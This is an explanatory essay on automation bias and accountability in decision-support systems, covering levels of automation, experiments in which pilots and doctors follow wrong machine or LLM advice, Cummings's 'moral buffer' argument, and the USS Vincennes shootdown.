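# Automation bias and accountability in the design of decision-support interfaces

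## What decision-support systems do and what it means to be responsible for using them

A decision-support system is software that informs, filters, ranks or recommends options while the person using it, called the operator, formally makes the decision. Hospitals use them to read scans, armed forces to identify targets, and welfare offices to select claims for closer review. The simplest kind is an alarm that sorts everything into "normal" and "abnormal". It is also the most widespread, according to Douer and Meyer (2019) in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, with versions in flight decks, control rooms, cars and medical equipment. Research on these systems covers two linked problems. Operators sometimes accept output they should have questioned, and when harm follows, it can be unclear who should answer for it.

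A radiologist who reads chest scans for signs of cancer may use software that analyses each scan before she opens it and draws a box around any spot that resembles a tumour. She studies the image, accepts or rejects each box, adds anything the software missed, and signs a report. Formally, the decision is entirely hers, but she sees the software's advice from the start. Even a scan without boxes conveys advice, since the absence of a box implies that there is nothing to find.

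### Automation bias and the errors it produces

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without looking for contrary information, or despite having it. Mary (Missy) Cummings uses the term this way in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), drawing on 1990s work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Cummings was then an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writing mainly about military systems, and her paper is one of the earliest to connect the bias with the question of who feels responsible.

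Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software draws no box around a small tumour, and the radiologist misses it. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, the software boxes a harmless scar, and the radiologist reports a tumour even though the image clearly shows a scar. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines commission more loosely, as following incorrect directions from the automation. The condition about contrary evidence is worth keeping because, without it, an operator who had no other information would count as biased.

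Kahn and colleagues also describe a case that did not involve AI. The UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, and 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement. Those who used the system's figures accepted them despite substantial evidence of errors, even though the figures could only be right if hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

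The same problems can be described by how people respond to advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the radiologist dismisses a box around a real tumour because the software has raised too many false alarms that week. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called these misuse and disuse in a 1997 paper that is still widely cited. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that overreliance is typically unintentional.

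An operator can accept wrong advice without being biased. If the radiologist examines the boxed spot carefully and everything visible in the image favours a tumour, she has good reason to accept the system's advice, even though it is wrong. Counting wrong answers is therefore not enough to measure the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, uses a method that Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review. It counts the cases in which the system's wrong output overturned a person's correct first judgment. For the radiologist, that would mean reading each scan and recording a verdict before switching on the boxes.

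Counting only overreliance would make a doctor who ignored the software altogether look good, even though she disregarded every correct warning. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of whether people catch a system's errors must also test whether they leave its correct output alone. Most engineers and psychologists use "automation bias" to mean only relying on a system too much, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) also applies it to relying on a system too little.

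### The ten-level scale

An operator's opportunity to make or correct mistakes depends partly on how much of the work the computer does. The usual scale for describing this comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people on the surface control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels, from no computer assistance to full computer control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised it in 2000, and the table paraphrases their version. The examples are approximate because changing a product's settings can move it up or down a level.

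| Level | What the computer does | A familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes and carries out every decision | A radiologist reading a scan without software |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A booking site that lists every flight on a given day |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A diagnostic aid that lists the three likeliest illnesses |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Scan software that boxes a suspected tumour |
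| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | A navigation app that changes route when the driver taps "accept" |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | A navigation app that changes route unless the driver taps "decline" within a few seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Automatic emergency braking with a dashboard warning |
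| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | An email filter that moves junk to a folder the user can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Bank software that screens card payments and messages the customer about a few |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, leaving the person no part | An airbag |

Cummings's definition of decision support covers everything from software that only presents data to full automation that leaves the operator out. The narrower definition used here covers levels 2 to 6. Level 6 is a borderline case because the person still formally holds the decision but can only veto the computer's choice. The US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the Iraq war, gave its operators ten seconds to veto. At level 7 and above, the computer acts before the person hears of it.

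A single level of automation leaves out a good deal, because a designer can automate each stage of a task to a different degree. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) explains that the 2000 revision splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. In the radiologist's case, a machine acquires the image, software analyses it with no help from her, the decision is automated at level 4, and she still orders the biopsy by hand. Calling the whole arrangement "level 4" would miss that she may never see what the software discarded during the analysis.

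The scale is also easy to confuse with the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 4 on the standards body's scale, a vehicle never requires a human to intervene, whereas at level 4 in the table, the system only makes a recommendation.

### Approving each decision and supervising with a power to step in

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. At level 5 the operator must approve each decision, so the process stops if the operator is distracted, asleep or overwhelmed. At level 6 the operator supervises and can step in, and the same lapse lets the computer's choice go ahead. The computer's proposal may be identical at both levels, and so may the screen, apart from one button. Engineers often call the approval arrangement having a human "in the loop" and the supervisory one having a human "on the loop".

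Full supervision involves more than vetoing single proposals. Douer and Meyer write that in what engineers call supervisory control, the human sets high-level goals, monitors the system and intervenes only if necessary. This arrangement suits fast or high-volume work because one person can watch over far more decisions than they could approve one by one. However, that person must keep paying attention even though the process mostly doesn't need it.

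Driver-assistance systems show how demanding that responsibility can be. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road and taking over. In the first fatal US crash involving the system, in 2016, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Kahn and colleagues report that the US road-safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes and concluded that Autopilot's design did too little to keep drivers engaged.

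Requiring a person's approval is often safer than having them supervise, but habit can erode the difference. A radiologist who has three hundred boxes to get through before evening, and clicks "accept" on each unless something looks wrong, is in practice only supervising, even though the procedure requires her approval. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists rubber-stamping among the known failures of placing a person in an automated process. The official level of automation is therefore not enough to establish how much the person contributed.

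### Three things that "responsibility" can mean

Suppose the radiologist accepts the box around the scar and reports a probable tumour, and the patient has an operation that turns out to have been unnecessary. Asking whether the radiologist was responsible raises at least three questions, which can have different answers.

One concerns her causal share, meaning how far she, rather than the system, determined the outcome. Her share is close to zero if she accepts every box and adds nothing of her own, because anyone who did the same would have produced the same reports. It is large if she rejects many boxes because of what she sees and finds tumours that the software missed. Douer and Meyer treat this share as an average over many decisions, because designers need to know what a person will contribute to a system in general. An inquiry into one operation is concerned more narrowly with whether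 her judgment made a difference that day.

Felt responsibility is the degree to which operators see the outcome as their own doing. The radiologist may blame herself for the operation, or she may blame the software. Neither reaction reliably shows how much she contributed to the outcome. A doctor can feel deep guilt about a tumour that no reader or software could have seen, and another can choose freely among three suggested diagnoses and still feel that the computer made the choice.

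Attributed responsibility is the blame or liability that others assign to the operator. The patient, the hospital, a newspaper and a court may each assign it differently, but all of them will notice who signed the report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts of when such blame is fair share three conditions: the person had some control over what happened, could have known the likely consequences, and was free to act otherwise. A decision-support system can weaken any of these. The radiologist may be unable to tell why the software drew a box, or a hospital rule may discourage her from rejecting one.

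The most troubling mismatch occurs when an operator takes full blame for harm that he or she did very little to cause. Douer and Meyer trace it to a gap between the operator's role, meaning the duties that an employer or the law assigns, and the operator's real influence over results. The operator may lack the authority to do what the role demands, or the system may be too opaque for the operator to use that authority well. Even an operator with full authority and a clear view may change little, because chance and the machine's behaviour determine most outcomes. Douer and Meyer point out that the operator may still be fully liable in law in all these situations.

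### Accountability

An operator is accountable when someone who can impose consequences expects them to explain and justify a decision. Psychologists use a similar idea, social accountability, which Cummings summarises as people having to explain and justify their social judgments about others. Accountability is a relationship between people and exists before anything goes wrong, although in everyday speech people use "accountable" and "responsible" as synonyms. If a radiologist must defend a sample of her readings to senior colleagues every month, she is accountable for the correct ones too. Blame comes after something has gone wrong, and can fall on someone who never had a chance to explain.

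Accountability does not depend on how much a person contributed to an outcome or on whether they feel responsible for it. A head of department may have to answer for a scan she never saw, and a doctor who must justify every reading may feel no personal stake in any of them.

Software cannot be held accountable in this way, because it cannot be sanctioned. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. Organisations can comply with that rule in name by having a person sign whatever the computer produces. That person can then be questioned, but if she had almost no influence on the decision, she can explain little beyond the fact that she signed.

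### Why designers keep a person in the process

The radiologist is at the screen both to catch the software's errors and to be accountable for the result.

The case for having a person catch a system's errors rests on the different weaknesses of people and machines. Crootof and colleagues describe algorithms as fast and consistent but brittle, meaning they can fail when a case differs slightly from those they were built for. People are slow, inconsistent and prone to fatigue, but they can recognise a situation that nobody planned for. Regulators hope that combining the two will provide the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues warn that the combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, with the human slowing the machine down while the machine's speed and rigidity impair the human's judgment.

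Making the user of a decision-support system answerable for a decision is valuable because others can question her about it. People can give reasons for their decisions, although Crootof and colleagues concede that scholars dispute how far such reasons are rationalisations after the event.

An interface can defeat either purpose. If the boxes appear before the radiologist has looked for herself, she may never form the independent view she needs to notice a mistake. If the screen presents the diagnosis as the computer's finding and she only has to click, she may stop regarding it as hers. Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for an interface or process that lets people distance themselves morally in this way.

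A measure that improves accountability may also increase automation bias. For example, a hospital might require a radiologist to write a paragraph of justification every time she rejects or changes the software's recommendation. Investigators of a bad outcome would then have a fuller account of her reasoning, but the extra writing would give her a new incentive to accept the recommendation, especially at the end of a long shift.

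## Why people defer to a system's recommendation

People accept wrong recommendations for reasons other than avoiding extra paperwork. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues staged an engine fire in a flight simulator and gave some pilots an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of those pilots shut it down, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

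### How attention gives way to acceptance

The usual explanation starts with attention. Pilots don't have time to look at everything, and when a system flags problems, the raw instrument readings become the least rewarding place to look, because most checks only confirm what the system already shows. Pilots therefore focus on tasks that aren't automated and glance at the readings only occasionally.

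Operators come to use the recommendation in place of their own search for information. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described this in 1998 as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Operators treat the recommendation as if someone had inspected the situation, when nobody has. They can also rely on an alarm's silence instead of searching.

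Contrary evidence may do no good because the operator never looks at it, looks at it without taking it in, or takes it in but still decides that the system is more likely to be right. Jovchevski and colleagues call a failure to look "weak automation bias" and deference despite known contrary evidence "strong automation bias". The difference matters to designers because moving a gauge next to the recommendation might help an operator who fails to look, but it does little for one who has read the gauge and trusts the software more.

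Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined these steps in one account, usually called the integrated model, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They treat automation bias and complacency (monitoring a system less closely than one should) as overlapping results of the same process. An operator's initial readiness to be complacent depends on the system, especially how reliable and consistent it has been, and on personal factors such as attitude to technology. Circumstances such as a heavy workload then lead the operator to check the underlying information less often, or with less thought, and lose track of the true situation. This does no harm until the system is wrong, when it leads to an error of omission or commission.

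The model also includes feedback from experience. Each uneventful hour without a check makes the next check seem less necessary, while a failure that the operator notices lowers trust, at least for a time. A very reliable system can therefore be hard to supervise. If it fails once a year, its operator gets almost no practice at catching failures and much evidence that checking is a waste of time.

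A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias among people who had only one task, such as reading a scan or an electrocardiogram, so competition between tasks cannot fully explain it. Researchers also disagree about the underlying cause. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the bias to excessive trust in the system, whereas Mosier and Skitka attribute it to a general habit of saving mental effort, which requires no particular belief about computers.

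### Skitka's flight tasks

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful. Eighty undergraduates completed simulated flights on a computer screen divided into quarters. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed marked points on a map and when gauges moved into a red zone. For half of the students, the last quarter of the screen held an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

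The experimenter warned those students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, and told them that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to flag six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
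| Misses among the six events that the aid failed to flag | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |

Aided students gave five more correct responses overall than unaided students. They gave about eleven more on the events that the aid handled properly, but about six fewer on the twelve that it got wrong, which were six events it failed to flag and six for which it gave a wrong directive. General carelessness cannot explain the drop, because unaided students caught 97% of the six unflagged events. Only one aided student resisted all six wrong directives, and 23% followed every one.

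Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unflagged events as 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which is an accuracy of 59%. The 65% may be a mix-up, since it equals the share of wrong directives that students followed. The total of 88.67 correct responses also adds up only with 2.44 misses.

Excessive trust does not obviously account for these errors. The aid flagged 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed 81% on average, so they relied heavily on an aid they considered fairly mediocre. However, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer omission errors (r = −.35) and commission errors (r = −.44). Skitka writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable erred least, but the signs in her table show the opposite. Distrust may have prevented errors, but it is equally possible that students who were watching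 the gauges caught more of the aid's failures and therefore reported more of them afterwards.

The same doubt applies to her finding on responsibility. In a questionnaire after the session, students rated how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Their ratings correlated at .44 with errors of omission and .66 with errors of commission, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These correlations are strong for a psychological questionnaire, although they come from 39 people. They fit the idea that students handed the job to the aid and then stopped watching, but a student who had stopped watching for some other reason might well give a high rating too.

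The results also fit poorly with the claim that attention moves to other work. If the aid had freed the students to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. Students with and without an aid also reported similar difficulty and effort. Skitka's measures do not show where any attention withdrawn from the gauges went.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

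The flight tasks could not show whether a student who followed a wrong directive had first looked at the gauges. Skitka therefore ran three studies that removed the need to look. In one, 70 students imagined flying an airliner and hearing a bang. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times, while Skitka varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport. She scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so people who discounted the gauges would have averaged well above zero.

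The average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equal. In the other studies, 69 students imagined a warning in a car and 61 imagined one in a nuclear power station, and the averages were −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people who commit errors of commission mostly fail to look for contrary evidence, but do not give it less weight once they have it.

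Students in the car and power-station studies showed a different bias. When one source recommended doing something and the other implied that nothing was wrong, they tended to side with the one recommending action. In the power station, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The tendency was strongest when failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radiation. In the car, it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood. In the flight tasks, the aid always recommended pressing something, while the gauges often implied doing nothing. Some of the 3.92 errors of commission may therefore reflect a preference for acting over waiting, which a gauge might have triggered just as well.

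The scenario studies only partly support Skitka's conclusion. An average near zero can hide people who lean in opposite directions, and the airliner study had two such groups. The students also answered a written question with the exact odds given, no time limit, and nothing else to monitor. The studies provide good evidence against an inbuilt preference for computers, but weaker evidence about how someone in mid-flight weighs a dial reading against a flashing message.

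People do discount evidence in some settings. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in earlier work by Skitka, belief in the superior judgment of computers strongly predicted compliance when the contrary information was easy to reach. They also cite the Patriot crews in Iraq, who deferred to the system even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. They report that Skitka thinks attention and effort matter more as information becomes harder to obtain. Misplaced trust is therefore the likelier explanation when the evidence is already on the screen, and a failure to look is likelier when the evidence takes work to find.

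### When checking is worth the trouble

If many errors come from not looking, it is useful to ask when looking pays. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an operator weighs the cost of checking a recommendation against the loss that the check might prevent, and considers only the part of that loss that he or she would bear. The operator checks when

*s* × *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

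Suppose a recommendation has a 6% chance of being wrong, checking has a 90% chance of revealing an error, an error that goes through causes a total loss of 100, and the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 2. Checking then prevents an average loss of 5.4 (0.06 × 0.9 × 100), so it is worthwhile for an operator who bears the whole loss. An operator who bears only a fifth of the loss gains 1.08 on average, which is less than the effort of checking, because most of the benefit goes to a patient, a passenger or an employer.

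| Situation | Expected gain to the operator | Cost of checking | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator bears the whole loss | 5.4 | 2 | Yes |
| The operator bears a fifth of the loss | 1.08 | 2 | No |
| The operator bears the whole loss, but the system errs only 2% of the time | 1.8 | 2 | No |
| The operator bears the whole loss, but checking reveals only 30% of errors | 1.8 | 2 | No |
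| The operator bears the whole loss, but checking takes three times the effort | 5.4 | 6 | No |

The row with the 2% error rate resembles Parasuraman and Manzey's problem of the very good system, but it involves no complacency. Even a conscientious operator would stop checking, and all the remaining errors would go through. The last two rows fit an observation in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, that people defer more as a system's output becomes harder to verify independently.

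Real operators don't do this calculation, and they would have to guess most of the quantities in it. Skitka's students guessed that the aid's directives were wrong about 18% of the time, three times the true rate. By this calculation, that belief should have made them check far more. They may have ignored it because an error in a psychology experiment has no consequences for a student, which would put *s* × *L* close to zero. They may also have acted out of habit rather than calculation, as the attention model predicts. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of checking, which is that operators learn how the system tends to fail.

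### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors follow wrong advice in experiments, even though they have more training than undergraduates and are used to answering for their judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles out a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

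Ten good suggestions followed by a 30% error rate is close to a worst case for the reader, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such errors happen in hospitals. But they show that expertise gives only partial protection. In aviation it may give none against some errors, since Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

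More recent experiments use large language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and all could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

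That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, it amounts to 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the bad advice probably lost even more. Because both groups had a chatbot, the trial compares wrong advice with right advice and cannot show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone. In an experiment with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points in a similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by adding cues about the model's accuracy.

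Time pressure should worsen automation bias if checking a recommendation takes time or effort, and evidence from pathology partly supports this. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. A wrong estimate from the system led experts to abandon a correct first judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and the rate was the same with and without the countdown. But the errors in those 38 assessments were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all the images, the experts also moved further towards the system's estimate when time was short.

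The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided. Experts who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes change their answer without help, so the system may not have caused all of the 7%.

The percentage also depends heavily on which decisions are counted. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, read a language model's answer with its cited sources, and then answered again. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%, but in most of the 736 decisions they had no opportunity to be misled. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor abandoned the correct answer 17 times, or 35%. The pathology study's 7% is likewise a share of all assessments, including those where the system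 was right, so it is not the chance that a wrong estimate misleads an expert.

Chanda and colleagues also provide evidence on whether people check the sources behind a recommendation. Their doctors had already committed to an answer and then had to judge whether each cited source supported the model's, so they could hardly have failed to look. When doctors thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. These doctors considered the evidence but misjudged it. The citations may not have caused the switches, because doctors who found the model's answer persuasive for other reasons could also have seen its sources as more supportive.

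### Whether deference is a bias at all

Deferring to a system can, on average, produce better results than working without it, so calling deference a bias can wrongly imply that people should defer less. In Skitka's experiment, a student who did exactly what the aid recommended, and nothing else, would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. Students working without the aid averaged 83.68, even though their instruments were never wrong.

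Jovchevski and colleagues describe two philosophical accounts of bias, which lead to different verdicts on deferring to a system. The first treats a bias as an assumption that helps people reach conclusions from incomplete evidence, so it is neither good nor bad in itself. The second treats a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness, so the verdict depends on which standard applies. A person who always follows a better system is not biased if the standard is the number of right answers over a long run. But if the standard is proper use of the evidence in the case at hand, the student who presses a button while the gauge shows that nothing is wrong has fallen short, however good the aid's record. The evidence-based standard suits decision support better, because an operator who applies only the long-run standard adds nothing to the system and cannot catch its errors.

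Whether the experts in the pathology study relied too much on the system overall depends on the benchmark. On average, they moved about 51% of the way from their own estimate towards the system's. *Stuck on Suggestions* treats this as moderate anchoring, meaning undue attachment to a number one has been given. The same paper cites research finding that moving about 50% towards independent advice is generally rational, and that people typically move only about 30%. By that benchmark, the experts took about the right amount of advice overall but gave too much weight to the system's wrong estimates.

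Jovchevski and colleagues also would not attribute automation bias to people who had no realistic chance to check a recommendation. Some commentators have seen automation bias in the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system that generated lists of potential targets in Gaza, because analysts reportedly approved some targets within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts did not have time to verify a target, the deaths that followed resulted from wrongful use of the system rather than a quirk of the analysts' psychology.

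Relying too little on a system can do as much harm as relying on it too much. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points above the doctors who did not have it, so doctors who deferred more would presumably have done better. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did improve with AI help, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), although they still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

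Doctors in the skin-disease study failed to adopt the model's correct answer in 36% of the cases where their own was wrong, and adopted its wrong answer in 35% of the cases where their own was right. Psychologists call a general reluctance to use advice from algorithms "algorithm aversion". Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that it can set in after people see an algorithm make a mistake, even if the algorithm outperforms human judgment.

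Evidence from real consultations is scarce. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is an exception. It reports a trial with actual patients that compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. However, the trial is a weak test of automation bias, because nobody planted errors in the chatbot's output, and copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot wrote roughly what the doctors would have written anyway.

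Deference can also depend on what the advice is. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following an algorithm's advice when it matches one's beliefs or stereotypes and disregarding it when it does not. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* raises the same concern about medicine. For example, a caseworker might accept a fraud warning about a claimant she already suspects but dismiss the same warning about one she likes. If she accepted about half of all warnings, she would appear to have a healthy scepticism, but she would miss the errors that agreed with her prejudices.

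## Cummings's argument that an interface can become a moral buffer

A person who leaves the checking to a computer may also come to feel that the computer made the decision. Mary Cummings wrote in 2006 that training might reduce automation bias, but that this loss of responsibility and accountability raises questions that are "much more difficult and ambiguous". She used the idea of a moral buffer to address them.

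Cummings first made the argument about weapons. *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* (2003) examined the control screen for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight with a mouse click. She suggested that a "user-friendly" screen for such a weapon could weaken its controllers' sense of responsibility, so that they decided faster and thought less about the consequences. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) also covered weapons that need a person only when their goal changes, and swarms of weapons, which distance people still further from individual decisions. The 2006 paper extended the argument to hospitals and any other system that can harm people.

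### The argument in steps

Cummings wrote an essay and did not number her claims. Put in order, they run roughly as follows:

1. Automation bias leads people to accept a computer's solution, and they may then feel that the machine is in charge.
2. Screens put physical and emotional distance between operators and the people their decisions affect, and people do harm more readily from a distance.
3. People treat computers as agents that act for themselves and can be at fault.
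4. A system that is usually right can come to seem a legitimate authority, so that following it feels like obeying.
5. People feel less responsible for a task they share with a group, and a computer may count as one more member of the group.
6. People who feel less responsible for a decision weigh its consequences less carefully.
7. Therefore, the interface of a system that can harm people may become a moral buffer, and designing it involves ethical choices as well as technical ones.

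Distance, agency, authority and group membership each lead separately to the same result, so the argument can still hold if one or two of them fail. But it depends on step 6, because the buffer would matter much less if operators who felt detached decided just as carefully as everyone else. The nearest thing to evidence for that step in the paper is a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors. However, having to justify their performance can change what people do whether or not they feel responsible.

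Cummings concludes cautiously that "the possibility exists" that an interface will create a moral buffer. Few people would deny that possibility, but a designer would also need to know how large the effect is and which features of a screen produce it.

### How a buffer differs from moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off their own disapproval so that they can behave badly without guilt. A soldier might tell himself that he was only following orders, or that the victims deserved it. Cummings distinguishes disengagement, which happens in a person's mind, from a moral buffer, which is an object or process, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes it less clear who is responsible. She adds that a buffer can enable disengagement.

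On this account, a buffer could affect even a doctor who would never look for an excuse. The remedy would also be different, because designers can change the screen but have little influence over an operator's conscience.

Cummings does not fully separate moral buffering from the mechanisms Bandura lists. She calls the military phrase "distant punishment", which refers to killing from afar, a euphemistic form of moral buffering, although a phrase is neither a device nor a procedure. Euphemism is already on Bandura's list, along with shifting responsibility to an authority and spreading it across a group. Cummings adds the claim that equipment can set off these mechanisms without anyone intending it.

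### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the climbing airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. Cummings blames a badly designed interface. The display did not show the rate at which the target's altitude was changing, so the crew had to calculate it during the battle by comparing readings taken at different times.

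The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) partly supports Cummings's argument. It confirms that the large screens used by the captain and his senior officers could not show altitude in real time. The investigating admiral recommended adding this as an option, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested a label reading "ascending" or "descending". The defence secretary promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

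The inquiry also found a design fault that Cummings does not mention. The ship could query an aircraft's transponder, which replies with a code that helps to tell military aircraft from civilian ones. An operator selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. Instead of following the airliner, his equipment kept querying an area near the airport for almost 90 seconds and probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. The operator attributed that code to the airliner and reported a possible F-14.

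The false report of a descent is harder to blame on the display. The crew's individual consoles did show altitude. The ship's recordings show that the airliner was climbing throughout and had reached nearly 13,000 feet when the first missile was launched. The crew member who kept announcing a descent had a console that should have shown him the plane was climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without looking at his own console, and later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it.

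A later account suggests that the design did mislead the crew about the descent, though through a different fault from the one Cummings describes. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history by the director of the US Navy's historical branch, the captain asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474. By then, the computer had renumbered the airliner 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. The captain was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. The inquiry did not reach this conclusion, but its timeline has a crew member briefly selecting a track 4474, about 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, roughly two minutes before the missiles were fired.

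The crew did not defer to a computer's recommendation on either account. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. He relied on his colleagues, so the case is a poor example of automation bias.

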